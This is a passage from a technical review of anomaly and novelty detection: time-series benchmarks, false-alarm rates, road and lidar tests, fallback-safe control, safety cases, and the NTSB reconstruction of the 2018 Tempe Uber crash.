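| MOMENT, fine-tuned (pretrained) | 0.39 | |
| Principal component analysis | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| PaAno | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| TSPulse, fine-tuned (pretrained) | 0.55 | |
| MSCAD | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Time-RCD with MAFT (pretrained) | 0.59 | |

Small differences in this table mean little. Park and Kang give KAN-AD a univariate score of 0.40, while Guo and colleagues give it 0.43, and that difference of 0.03 is almost as large as the gap between PaAno and MSCAD. An average score also doesn't show which detector suits which machine. *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026) notes that surveys agree no detector works best everywhere. *Normality Constraint Learning* (2026), which tests a way to improve ten foundation models without retraining them, still includes simple one-line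 rules among its comparisons.

The multivariate scores also call for caution because MSCAD, the best multivariate detector in the table, scores each channel separately and then averages the scores. If one of 38 sensors fails, its score has a weight of only 1/38, so the fault may barely change the average, just as a single faulty sensor barely changes a distance over thousands of dimensions. MSCAD also cannot detect a fault that is visible only in the relation between channels, like the stuck speed sensor in the three-sensor example. It ranks first despite ignoring such relations, which may reflect the benchmark more than real machines.

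These tests are also easier than live operation. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026), which studies how to divide the TSB-AD series into windows, uses the complete recording to set the scale of the data before it scores any point. It calls this offline detection, as distinct from online detection. A runtime monitor in a car has to score readings during the drive, so it cannot use the average of the complete recording.

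### Raw input against chosen features

TSB-AD offers a fairly direct comparison between detectors that take raw windows and detectors that take hand-engineered features. Attia El Hili and colleagues computed ten simple statistics for each window of a series, among them the standard deviation, the skewness and the correlation between neighbouring readings. For each statistic X, they took its median m over all windows of the series and scored a window by

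$$|Z| = \frac{|X - m|}{\mathrm{median}\,|X - m|}$$

averaged over the chosen statistics. Nothing in the detector is trained beyond these medians. It reached a univariate score of 0.529, practically the same as PaAno's 0.53. Attia El Hili and colleagues report that it beats the best neural network on the leaderboard, which scored 0.45, but their comparison does not include PaAno or MSCAD.

The two detectors differ in more than their input, so the tie does not show that the choice of input makes no difference. PaAno learns from the normal part of each series, while the statistical detector takes its medians from the whole series, including the part with the anomalies. The statistical detector also uses labelled anomalies from other series in the same field to select two to five statistics for that field, which a team looking for hazards nobody has seen cannot do. When it uses all ten statistics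 instead, its score falls to 0.435, close to that of principal component analysis.

In a second experiment, Attia El Hili and colleagues kept the detector the same and changed only the statistics, to isolate the effect of the features. catch22, a general library of 22 statistics, scored 0.362, well below the ten hand-picked ones. The researchers then showed a language model plots of normal and anomalous windows and asked it to write ten functions to tell them apart. These functions scored 0.569 on average, and combining them with the hand-picked statistics gave 0.588. Weaker language models gave lower scores, but adding the hand-picked statistics helped in all twelve runs.

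Recordings of human activity show why the choice of features matters. Many anomalies in them are shifts in level, as when a signal that varies around 20 starts to vary around 60. None of the ten hand-picked statistics measures the level, and the detector scored only 0.238 with them. The language model identified the shifts in the plots and proposed the mean, median and minimum as features, which helped raise the score to 0.513. However, the model had been given labelled examples of the kind of anomaly it was supposed to help find.

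Detectors that learn from raw windows can have the same blind spot. PaAno rescales each channel in every patch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which makes it less sensitive to drift. The rescaling also makes a patch with the values 19, 20, 21 identical to one with the values 59, 60, 61. The detector may detect the jump between these levels, but it can't distinguish the new level from the old one. The rescaling is a human choice about what to ignore, and it contributes more to the result than the training does. Removing it lowers the univariate score from 0.530 to 0.453, while removing both training objectives, which presumably leaves the network with its random starting weights, lowers the score only to 0.480.

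Selecting statistical features automatically can reduce the need for expert judgement. One experiment with environmental sensors started with 794 ready-made functions and kept those that best predicted the average or the spread of the next few readings, which requires no labelled anomalies. The local outlier factor then used the selected features to learn what was normal from as little as three days of data. It did better overall than four other detectors on three collections of sensor readings.

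All five detectors received the same selected features, so the comparison shows that the local outlier factor made good use of them. It did not test how a network would have done with the raw readings. On two of the collections, the labels came from simple rules, such as "more than three standard deviations from the mean", and features that capture spikes will tend to agree with such labels. The third test used a single temperature series with five artificial anomalies. Features chosen to predict one target missed the noisy stretch, and features chosen for the other found it but sometimes raised a false alarm. Only the merged set found all five without a false alarm, and the two sets were merged after the separate results were in.

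A cleaner test would run the same detector on raw windows and on features, with the same normal data, and hide some kinds of anomaly from the developers until the end. On present evidence, detectors using raw input can match those using good statistical features on these benchmarks. It is still unclear whether they find more of the anomalies that no expert would have thought to measure.

### What a false-alarm rate means per hour

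The scores above do not measure how often an alarm would sound. A detector that reads 10 frames a second scores 36,000 frames an hour. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the rate at which FPR95 is measured, it flags 1,800 normal frames every hour. If a vehicle's operators will accept one false alarm per 100 hours, the detector may flag only one normal frame in 3.6 million.

As with photographs, the rarity of novel inputs makes this worse. Suppose one frame in 100,000 is novel, and the detector flags 95% of novel frames and 5% of normal ones. In 10 million frames, it catches 95 of the 100 novel frames and raises about 500,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 5,300 is correct. The problem is hard to see on TSB-AD, much as it is on balanced sets of photographs, because about 5% of TSB-AD's points are anomalous.

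A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more novel frames. If the scores of normal and novel frames follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 95% of novel frames at a false-alarm rate of 5% would catch only about 4% at a rate of 3 in 10 million. To catch 95% at the stricter rate, the two curves would have to be twice as far apart. Conformal thresholds can control the false-alarm rate, but they cannot increase the separation between the two sets of scores.

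These figures are all per frame, and neighbouring frames are strongly correlated. A patch of glare that the detector wrongly flags may stay in view for five seconds and cause 50 false alarms in a row. If every false alarm came in such a group, the 1,800 flagged frames would make 36 separate incidents an hour, or one every 100 seconds instead of one every two seconds. That is still far too many for a car that pulls over each time.

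Correlation between errors also makes it less effective to wait for three flagged frames in a row before raising an alarm. If errors were independent and each frame had a 5% chance of one, the chance of three in a row would be 1 in 8,000, and about 4.5 such runs would begin each hour. But if each error lasts 50 frames, the rule removes hardly any of them, and it delays every correct alarm by two frames, or a fifth of a second.

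Testing for very rare false alarms also takes a long time. At 10 readings a second, a multivariate series of average length in TSB-AD would last about three hours. A detector that averages one false alarm every ten hours on the road could easily produce none in that series. Even 100 hours without a false alarm would not be convincing, since a detector that averages one per 100 hours has a 37% chance of producing none in that time. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than one per 100 hours would take about 300 hours without a false alarm, and those hours would have to cover the weather and places in which the system will work.

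### Drift, ageing and updates on the stream

Even if a detector passes such a test, its false-alarm rate may soon rise as sensors age, lenses get scratched, and machines run hotter in summer. These are usually covariate shifts, but the detector compares new readings with old normal data, so it cannot distinguish an ageing thermometer from an overheating pump.

A threshold high enough to make alarms rare is especially sensitive to drift. Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is five standard deviations above the mean, which gives about one flagged frame per 100 hours. If ageing raises all scores by one standard deviation, the detector flags about one frame an hour. If it raises them by two, the detector flags nearly 50 an hour.

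Park and Kang suggest updating PaAno's memory as it runs, replacing the oldest vectors with vectors from recent normal patches. The detector can then follow gradual changes without retraining the network. This has the same problem as regular recalibration, because a slow fault can enter the memory too.

For example, suppose a bearing normally runs at 60 to 62 degrees, and a detector raises an alarm if a reading is more than 1 degree from the nearest stored reading. The bearing starts to fail, and its temperature rises from 62 degrees by 0.01 degrees per reading. With a fixed memory, the detector raises an alarm after about 100 readings. With a queue of the latest 1,000 readings, it raises no alarm while the temperature rises, because each new reading is only 0.01 degrees from the previous one. After 3,000 readings, the bearing is at 92 degrees and the queue covers roughly 82 to 92. If an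 engineer then replaces the bearing and the temperature returns to 61, the detector with the queue raises its first alarm.

Storing only the readings that raised no alarm does not solve the problem. The failing bearing never raises an alarm, so all its readings enter the memory. If the operators switch the machine to a new speed at which 70 degrees is normal, every reading raises an alarm and none enters the memory, so the alarms continue until a person steps in.

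One safeguard is to keep the original memory alongside the queue and measure how far the queue has drifted from it. In the example, the growing gap would show up long before the temperature reached 92 degrees, but it would not reveal the cause. Redundant sensors can help find the cause. If one of three thermometers drifts from the other two, it is probably ageing. If all three rise together, the bearing may be failing or the summer may be hot, and an engineer has to find out which before the new readings count as normal.

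## Tests on road scenes and robots

A road scene combines the difficulties of photographs and sensor streams. An unfamiliar object may cover a tiny part of an image with millions of pixels, new frames arrive many times a second, and the car has to act on the result. Tests on roads and robots differ mainly in how many of these difficulties they include.

### Scoring unknown objects pixel by pixel

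A driving system must locate unfamiliar objects as well as detect them, so road benchmarks require an anomaly score for every pixel. Most detectors start from semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns each pixel a class such as road, car or person. They give high scores to pixels whose class is uncertain.

Li and colleagues describe the main datasets in their review of 3D applications. Lost and Found contains pictures of small obstacles on the road. Fishyscapes inserts unfamiliar objects into Cityscapes, a widely used set of urban street scenes, and adds the Lost and Found scenes that suit networks trained on Cityscapes. SegmentMeIfYouCan has a wider range of objects and more performance measures.

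These benchmarks usually report average precision, which is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, averaged over all levels of recall. They also report FPR95, but with the roles of normal and anomalous pixels reversed, so a false positive is a false alarm. On road benchmarks, FPR95 is the share of normal pixels that the detector flags when its threshold catches 95% of the anomalous ones.

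Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, tested two segmentation networks on Lost and Found. The better one, Prior2Former, had an average precision of 66.6% and an FPR95 of 16.8%. Unlike many rival methods, neither network was trained on examples of outliers. If an obstacle covers 2,000 pixels out of a million, an FPR95 of 16.8% means that detecting 1,900 of them also flags about 168,000 normal pixels. A car would need a much stricter threshold, which would miss more of the obstacle, but that may be acceptable because the car can avoid the obstacle without identifying every pixel of it.

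Pixel counts also favour large objects. Suppose a crate close to the car covers 10,000 pixels and four more distant crates cover 100 each. A detector that finds only the near crate catches 96% of the anomalous pixels but only one of the five crates. SegmentMeIfYouCan therefore also scores detectors on whole objects.

Scoring each pixel separately causes false alarms along the edges of ordinary objects, where a pixel could belong to either side. Mask2Anomaly reduces these false alarms by scoring whole regions. Other methods generate a new image from the segmentation labels and compare it with the photograph. If the network labels a crate as part road and part car, the generated image will show road and car there, and the mismatch reveals the crate. But flaws in the generated image can also look like anomalies.

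Many road detectors use outlier exposure, training on street scenes with objects pasted in from other photographs. As in the image experiments, this can make the network worse at recognising known classes. Residual pattern learning avoids the problem by freezing the segmentation network and training only a small added module to find outliers.

People chose the obstacles in Lost and Found and the pasted objects in Fishyscapes, and decided where to put them. A typical test object stands still in plain view. These tests provide little evidence about how detectors handle things that move unpredictably, things half hidden behind a van, or familiar things in the wrong place. They also score individual frames and contain too little ordinary driving to measure false alarms per hour.

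### Unknown objects in lidar scans

Lidar measures shape directly and works in the dark, so it seems well suited to finding objects nobody has labelled. Yet Li and colleagues found relatively little research on using it this way and no benchmark made for the purpose.

One difficulty is that a lidar scan contains few points on a distant object. If the laser takes a measurement every 0.2 degrees horizontally and every 0.4 degrees vertically, a box 35 centimetres wide and tall returns about 50 points at 10 metres. At 50 metres it returns only two, which are too few to show much of its shape.

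Huang and colleagues tested five standard detectors, including max softmax, the Mahalanobis distance and a normalizing flow, on a network that draws boxes around objects in lidar scans. They had no suitable recordings of unknown objects, so they inserted objects from other datasets and a simulator into scans from KITTI, a driving dataset. Kösel and colleagues argue that inserted objects may reflect the laser with the wrong strength, and that other objects don't partly hide them as they would in a real scene. A detector could therefore succeed by recognising that an object was inserted rather than that it is unfamiliar. Kösel and colleagues propose testing on real scans from nuScenes instead, although they train their detector on artificial outliers, which they make by resizing familiar objects.

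Many of these detectors also depend on an earlier step to draw a box around the object. One comparison on nuScenes used boxes drawn by human annotators. On the road, a network trained to find cars and pedestrians may draw no box around a fallen mattress, and the anomaly detector then has nothing to score.

Seppänen and colleagues make this step less dependent on known classes. Their system removes the points that belong to the ground, groups the rest into clusters, and then classifies each cluster or rejects it as unknown. It processes 76 scans a second on an old consumer graphics card, or about 13 milliseconds per scan. The lidar on a nuScenes car leaves 50 milliseconds between sweeps, so speed need not be an obstacle. However, ground removal could also remove a mattress that lies flat.

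### Testing new objects and new conditions separately

Engineers often define difficult driving situations, or corner cases, by example. Schmidt and colleagues point out that one published list counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, even though the BMW and Daimler systems that drive without constant human supervision work only in traffic jams. They propose a definition based on the training data instead. An input x with the correct label y is a corner case if

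$$P_{\text{train}}(x, y) \approx 0$$

A snowy street therefore stops being a corner case once the training data contain enough snowy streets. Schmidt and colleagues then apply the distinction between semantic and covariate shift. They assume that a semantic corner case affects only part of the image while a covariate one affects all of it, and their framework has a separate detector for each.

The semantic detector is a segmentation network that estimates how much evidence it has for each class at each pixel. With K classes and evidence values κ₁ to κ_K, the uncertainty is

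$$u = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\kappa_k}$$

If there are four classes and the evidence is 37, 1, 1 and 1, the uncertainty is 4/40, or 0.1. If the evidence is 19, 19, 1 and 1, the pixel is hard to label, but the uncertainty is still 0.1 because there is plenty of evidence for two familiar classes. If the evidence is 1 for every class, the uncertainty rises to 1. This measure can therefore avoid treating a doubtful label as a sign of novelty, but it works only if the network assigns little evidence to every known class when an object is new.

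For covariate cases, Schmidt and colleagues average the network's internal features over the whole image and measure how unusual the average is. One version fits a Gaussian mixture to the averages of the training images, and another uses the distance to the 50th-nearest training image. Averaging makes the detector sensitive to changes across the whole image but not to small objects. In a test of simulated sensor faults, the detector could not reliably detect white boxes that covered less than 0.7% of the image.

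The networks were trained on Cityscapes, and the detector was tested on whether it could tell Cityscapes images from those of other datasets. The table compares the Gaussian mixture with a simpler score, Prior2Former's uncertainty averaged over all pixels.

| AUROC, with Cityscapes as normal | Density of averaged features | Average pixel uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Indian roads | 0.998 | 0.702 |
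| A2D2, another driving dataset | 0.999 | 0.185 |
| ACDC, real fog, rain, snow and night | 0.999 | 0.449 |
| Cityscapes with added rain | 0.991 | 0.497 |
| Cityscapes with added fog | 0.845 | 0.660 |

Average pixel uncertainty is a poor detector of changed conditions, and on A2D2 it usually rated unfamiliar images as more normal than familiar ones. The density score did much better, but its three highest results all come from datasets recorded with other cameras. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that camera differences explain why added rain scored slightly lower. A detector that recognised only the camera could have produced the scores in the first three rows. Testing for weather alone would require comparing clear and foggy drives recorded by the same car.

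The fog experiment avoids this problem because it added artificial fog to the same photographs. The detector's AUROC was 0.68 for the thinnest fog, 0.87 for the middle level and 0.985 for the thickest. Over the same range, Prior2Former's segmentation score, which measures the overlap between predicted and correct regions, fell from 75.8% to 68.5%. The fog that was hardest to detect also did the least harm. Schmidt and colleagues report strong correlations between detection and harm, but each is based on only three levels of fog. With three points, a correlation as strong as the −0.93 between AUROC and Prior2Former's score would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

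They also added fog to Lost and Found to test whether unfamiliar conditions make unfamiliar objects harder to find. Prior2Former's average precision rose slightly, from 66.6% without fog to 69.6% in the thickest fog. The other network, U3HS, fell from 55.8% to 50.1%, and its FPR95 rose from 26% to 41%. Testing obstacle detection in clear weather is therefore not enough to choose a detector for bad weather.

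### Hazards in dashcam videos

Dashcam recordings reduce the need for staged obstacles because they show events that happened to real drivers. The COOOL benchmark consists of more than 200 dashcam videos with hazards that driving datasets usually lack, such as kangaroos, wild boars, smoke and plastic bags blowing across the road. Its annotations also record when the driver reacted.

*2COOOL* (AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a second challenge, which combined these videos with two other collections, for a total of about 700. For each clip, an entrant's system had to estimate the time until the hazard, classify the clip as showing a hazard, an accident or neither, name the type of hazard, count the parties involved, and judge how severe any crash was. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, would then turn the answers into a short written report.

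A written report can describe hazards that are not on any list of classes. For example, a system can report "debris falls from a truck ahead" even if it has no class for debris. But free text is harder to score than a label. The organisers planned to measure overlap with reference descriptions automatically and to have people rank the best entries. Human judgement is important because "a deer runs out from the left" and "a deer runs out from the right" have almost identical wording but call for different manoeuvres.

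People and vision-language models both wrote the reference descriptions, and people checked the models' work. This may favor entries that use similar models and describe scenes in a similar way. A good description also doesn't prove that a car could have avoided the hazard, because a system can watch the whole clip before describing the accident. Of the five tasks, estimating the time until the hazard is closest to what a moving car needs.

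### Familiar objects in unfamiliar combinations

The traffic light on the back of a lorry remains difficult for all the detectors described so far, because each pixel belongs to a known class and the lidar returns normal shapes. Schmidt and colleagues classify such a scene as a contextual anomaly, a known object in an unusual location. They argue that if a network's output depends on location, the network may process the object as unknown; otherwise the scene is not a corner case for that network. The danger arises later, when the planner treats the light as an instruction.

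Comparing frames over time can help distinguish a traffic light that governs a junction from one carried on a lorry, because only the second moves with the traffic. Engineers could write a rule that ignores moving traffic lights, but only after somebody has thought of the problem. Schmidt and colleagues' framework processes each frame separately, and they leave reasoning over time to future work.

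Language models offer a more general approach, because the text they learn from contains much about which things normally occur together. Elhafsi and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, used an object detector to turn camera images into written descriptions, then asked a language model whether anything in the scene might mislead the driving system. Their simulated scenes included billboards showing stop signs and lorries carrying traffic lights. The model's judgements broadly agreed with human reasoning.

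Such a monitor needs the object detector's description to include the relations between objects. If a traffic light on the back of a lorry is described only as "traffic light, lorry, road", the language model cannot distinguish the scene from an ordinary junction.

Delay is another problem. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 28 metres in the two seconds a language model might take to respond. False alarms would also be frequent, at 36 an hour if the car runs the model once a second and the model wrongly reports a danger 1% of the time.

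To reduce the delay, Sinha and colleagues (2024) divided the work between two models in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*. A fast detector converts the scene description into a vector and compares it with vectors from normal scenes. A slower language model reasons about what to do only if the vector is unusual. Even when it used a fairly small language model, the fast detector found anomalies better than the GPT models asked to reason about each scene. Like earlier methods, it measures distance in a learned representation, but this representation comes from language as well as images. It also requires a record of normal scenes.

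*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes a related monitor by Greer and Trivedi. It uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, to convert driving images into vectors, then groups the vectors into clusters and flags images that belong to none of them. Engineers can also describe the expected conditions in words, such as a clear, bright and open road, and have the monitor flag images that don't match. The monitor might not flag the lorry, because a traffic light's position may affect the vector too little to move the image out of its usual cluster.

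### Novelty and model error

Guérin and colleagues (2023) raise a more basic objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They argue that, for safety, a runtime monitor should detect wrong outputs rather than new inputs, because a model can fail on familiar inputs and succeed on new ones.

Suppose a vehicle's perception system processes 10,000 frames:

| | Output correct | Output wrong |
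|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | 9,310 (a car in daylight) | 190 (a pedestrian half hidden by a van) |
| New input | 350 (a parked car in the first snow) | 150 (a OneWheel rider taken for a pedestrian) |

A perfect novelty detector would flag all 500 new frames. The output is correct in 350 of them, so 70% of the alarms are unnecessary. The detector would also miss 190 of the 340 errors. An ideal error detector would flag those 340 frames and no others. An imperfect novelty detector could be more useful than a perfect one if it happened to flag frames with half-hidden pedestrians.

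Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, similarly distinguish a shift in the distribution of inputs from doubt about a particular model's competence. Even without a shift, a model can do badly on rare inputs that its training data barely covered. The same input may also be safe for one model and dangerous for another, so competence depends on both the model and the input.

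The reply to Guérin and colleagues is that nobody can learn in advance to predict errors on unknown inputs. Engineers can train an error detector on the 190 familiar failures, because they can collect more examples of half-hidden pedestrians and compare the system's output with the correct labels. They have no such examples for an object that doesn't exist yet. A detector trained on known errors may generalise to that object, but neither nominal data nor known errors can guarantee that it will. A monitor can at least measure novelty without the correct labels.

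The two targets are therefore useful for different cells of the table. Error prediction can deal with recurring failures on familiar inputs, while a novelty score gives some protection where no failures have been recorded. Using both would catch more errors but also produce the false alarms of both, and the novelty detector would still flag the 350 correct outputs on new inputs.

### Monitors and the actions they trigger

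Even a perception error may not matter. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that fails to detect two unfamiliar objects, a distant bird and a nearby tree. The perception network makes the same kind of error in both cases, but only missing the tree is likely to cause a crash. They argue that engineers should judge a monitor by its effect on the whole system, including the planner and the controls.

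A robot still has to do something when its monitor reports that the camera data are unreliable. If a drone's fallback is to land at once, an alarm over a busy road could cause the accident it was supposed to prevent. The choice is easier for a household robot, which can leave an unfamiliar object alone. It could also compare the grip proposed by its neural network with one from an older, simpler method and stop if the two disagree.

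When testing a whole system, how errors are grouped is also more informative than how many there are, because a controller may tolerate a single missed detection but not ten in a row. A vision network usually trains on a shuffled mixture of weather conditions, but a car may encounter only one kind of weather on a given trip, so if fog causes errors, they occur frame after frame.

Robots also influence the data they receive. If a team trains a model on data from a slow, cautious drone and then uses that model to fly fast, other aircraft may react differently, so the drone's own behaviour causes a distribution shift. In some cases, slowing down is a safe response that also returns the drone to conditions like those in its training data.

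Over longer periods, a monitor can help choose which recordings to keep. A small drone cannot store all the data it collects. Saving data only after a crash would miss most of the useful cases, because crashes are rare even when individual components often make errors. An alarm that was no use during the flight may still help engineers retrain the drone's network.

### A controller that keeps a way out

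*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) presents a controller that makes sure a safe response exists before an alarm sounds. It uses model predictive control (MPC), in which a computer repeatedly plans several steps ahead and carries out only the first.

Their controller makes two plans at every step. The normal plan uses the camera to pursue the goal. The fallback plan uses only measurements, such as speed, that remain reliable if the camera system fails, and it must end in a recovery set, a group of states in which the robot can stay safe without the camera. For a drone, this could be standing still on the ground, away from any road.

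Both plans must begin with the same action, so the controller can take it without giving up the fallback. If the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the controller follows the rest of the fallback plan it made before the alarm. It therefore doesn't need the camera's latest estimate, which may be wrong.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a barrier that only its camera can detect. The car makes a new plan every half second, and it needs 10 metres to stop. When the camera system works properly, its distance estimate is wrong by at most 1 metre.

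- At an estimated distance of 20 metres, the car can continue at the same speed for another half second. It will cover 5 metres and still have at least 20 − 1 − 5 = 14 metres in which to stop.
- Half a second later, the estimate is 15 metres. Continuing for another half second could leave only 9 metres, which is too little, so the car has to start slowing down now.

The car slows down even though no alarm has sounded, so that the fallback remains possible. A larger allowance for camera error would make the car slow down earlier, while a smaller one would make the monitor trigger the fallback more often.

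The fallback works only if the alarm comes no later than the first serious error. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone therefore define a failure as an estimation error larger than the controller can tolerate, and use recorded failures to set the alarm threshold. This partly answers Guérin and colleagues, because the threshold depends on error even though the score can still measure novelty.

For each calibration run in which the camera system fails, the method records the anomaly score at the moment of the first failure. It uses only one score per run because neighbouring frames are not independent. Suppose there are 39 such scores and the alarm sounds whenever a new score reaches the second-lowest of them. If the next failure comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to have any of 40 ranks. The alarm misses the failure only if its score has one of the two lowest ranks, so the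 chance of a miss is 2/40, or 5%.

This method uses scores from failures to limit misses, whereas the usual conformal p-value uses nominal scores to limit false alarms. A useless anomaly score would still satisfy the guarantee, but the robot would keep stopping unnecessarily.

Let n be the number of calibration failures and δ the risk setting that determines the threshold. Provided that the controller has a valid fallback plan at the start, the overall guarantee is

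$$P(\text{safe throughout}) \ge 1 - \delta - \frac{1}{n+1} - \mathrm{TV}$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the failures in use differ from those in calibration. It is 0 if they follow the same distribution and 1 if they have nothing in common. With 39 failures, a δ of 0.05 and no difference, the robot stays safe with a probability of at least 92.5%. If a fifth of the failures in use are of a kind that never occurred during calibration, TV is at least 0.2 and the guarantee drops to 72.5% or less.

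Strict safety targets require many examples of failures. To guarantee a risk of at most 1% with a monitor that doesn't sound all the time, the team needs more than 99 examples. For a risk of one in a million, it needs about a million. The guarantee also assumes that the fallback sensors are always accurate.

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone first tested the planning method on a simulated drone with a perfect monitor. In one test, the drone's vision failed while it was landing. An ordinary controller crashed, while the new one flew away into open space. In another, the drone had to cross a road where it was not allowed to land. It slowed before the road and crossed only after finding a fallback plan that reached safe ground on the far side. Another controller, which looked for a fallback only after the failure, had to land on the road.

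They then tested the complete system in a realistic flight simulator. A network estimated an aircraft's position and heading on a runway from camera images. It was trained on 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings, then tested in rain and snow and at different times of day. The anomaly score was the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, and the fallback was to brake until the aircraft stopped. An estimate counted as a failure if it was off by more than 1.3 metres or 7 degrees.

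After 100 calibration runs, the researchers made 900 test runs. The rate of missed failures stayed within the guarantee at every risk setting, and there were hardly any false alarms even at a risk of 5%. With the risk set at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs that triggered the fallback, the aircraft would have left the runway without it.

These are good results, and they required far fewer calibration runs than training images. But the calibration and test runs drew their weather from the same distribution. The experiment therefore shows that a novelty score can reliably warn of failures the team has already sampled, but does not show whether it can warn of new kinds of failure. An aircraft alone on a runway also has an unusually simple recovery set, whereas a car that stops in a motorway lane is not safe, because other vehicles keep moving.

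The controller has no way to return to normal operation after an alarm, so a brief false alarm ends the mission. The two-stage monitor that Sinha and colleagues published in 2024 allows a more flexible response. When the fast detector flags a scene, the controller keeps several fallback plans available while the language model selects one. For example, a drone could keep both a field and a rooftop within reach. This allows for the model's delay, but it also limits the drone's movements until the answer arrives and makes the choice of plan depend on the language model.

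### What a developer has to show

Developers usually have to present a safety case before a system goes into use. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated purpose. To explain where a novelty detector fits into a safety case, Hodge and colleagues first distinguish the operational design domain from what the model has learned.

Their example is a network that recognises traffic signs for a car sold in Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the training data may contain too few examples for the network to learn it. The network may also fail to learn a sign that the data cover well, because of how the engineers trained it. A novelty detector is best suited to the first two cases. In the third, the input may not look new, so the developer needs ordinary accuracy tests to find the problem.

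Hodge and colleagues ask for measurable requirements, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate, because engineers can't test a requirement for "a robust detector". The requirement should follow from the hazards of the whole system. The developer also has to specify what happens after an alarm, such as a call to a human operator or a fallback with reduced performance, and design the system to respond in time. A blurred road sign and a new one may need different responses, so a single score may not be enough.

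Developers should also have evidence that the data cover the operational design domain (ODD), leave out irrelevant material, are labelled accurately, and have a suitable balance between classes and conditions. Independent testers should then check the model on data that its developers did not use. After release, the developers have to keep checking that their assumptions hold. A new road layout may require changes to the perception model, the novelty detector and the safety case together.

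ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles. It addresses hazards that arise when nothing is broken, but the system as designed cannot handle a situation or people misuse it in a foreseeable way. In a typical case, a camera network mistakes a light on a lorry for a signal, although every component may be working to specification.

The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios, for example by improving the sensors or restricting the ODD. They must also look for unknown hazardous scenarios and show that the remaining risk from them is acceptably low. Once they find such a scenario, they can analyse and test it as a known one.

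A novelty detector can support this search by selecting unusual recordings for people to inspect, but a lack of alarms is weak evidence that no hazards remain. The car that keeps its distance only because a pedestrian jumps aside may produce no unusual images. Driving without incident is stronger evidence, but it takes a long time to collect. By the same arithmetic as for rare false alarms, showing that dangerous failures occur no more than once per million hours would require about three million hours without one. With 100 cars driving ten hours a day, that would take more than eight years, and a major software change during that time would weaken the evidence from the hours already driven.

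## Accident investigations and recalls of deployed vehicles

Vehicles on public roads meet hazards that nobody selected for a test, and public accident investigations and recall filings describe some of the cases they handled badly. Accident investigations reconstruct a single crash in detail, partly from the vehicle's own data. In a recall filing, which is much shorter, a manufacturer describes a safety defect and its remedy to the regulator, which in the United States is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

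### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk, but the road was dry and had street lighting. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a timeline of what the car's software did in the last six seconds before the collision.

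The car carried one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras for driving, and its system reported no failures. The software classified each detected object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted the object's path from its tracking history, the positions at which the sensors had recently detected it, and from a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to continue along that lane.

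Two rules in this design mattered in the Tempe crash. When an object's class changed, the software ignored that object's tracking history. The software also assumed that objects classed as "other" would stay where they were, because they had no goal.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
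| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, the woman would have moved about 4 metres sideways between 5.6 and 2.6 seconds before impact, roughly the width of a lane. Her past positions could have shown that she was crossing, whatever class the software assigned her. But each time the software changed her class, it stopped using her earlier positions. It then predicted that she would stand still or, if the new class lasted a little longer, travel along the lane beside the car.

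The design also made no allowance for people who cross outside a crosswalk, and the NTSB gives this as the reason the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from their movement, but only while it continued to classify them as pedestrians.

The "other" class is a form of open-set recognition, because it lets the system reject all the known classes. The system put the woman in this class several times. This made the prediction worse, because the planner assumed that "other" objects were standing still and treated them as obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path.

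The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then began "action suppression", a one-second delay during which it checked the hazard and the operator could take over. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The operator received no warning when the delay began, and the car travelled about 19 metres during the delay.

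Uber had also limited how hard the system could brake automatically, to 7 metres per second squared, and how quickly the braking could build up. If the car could not avoid a collision within these limits, the system would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact.

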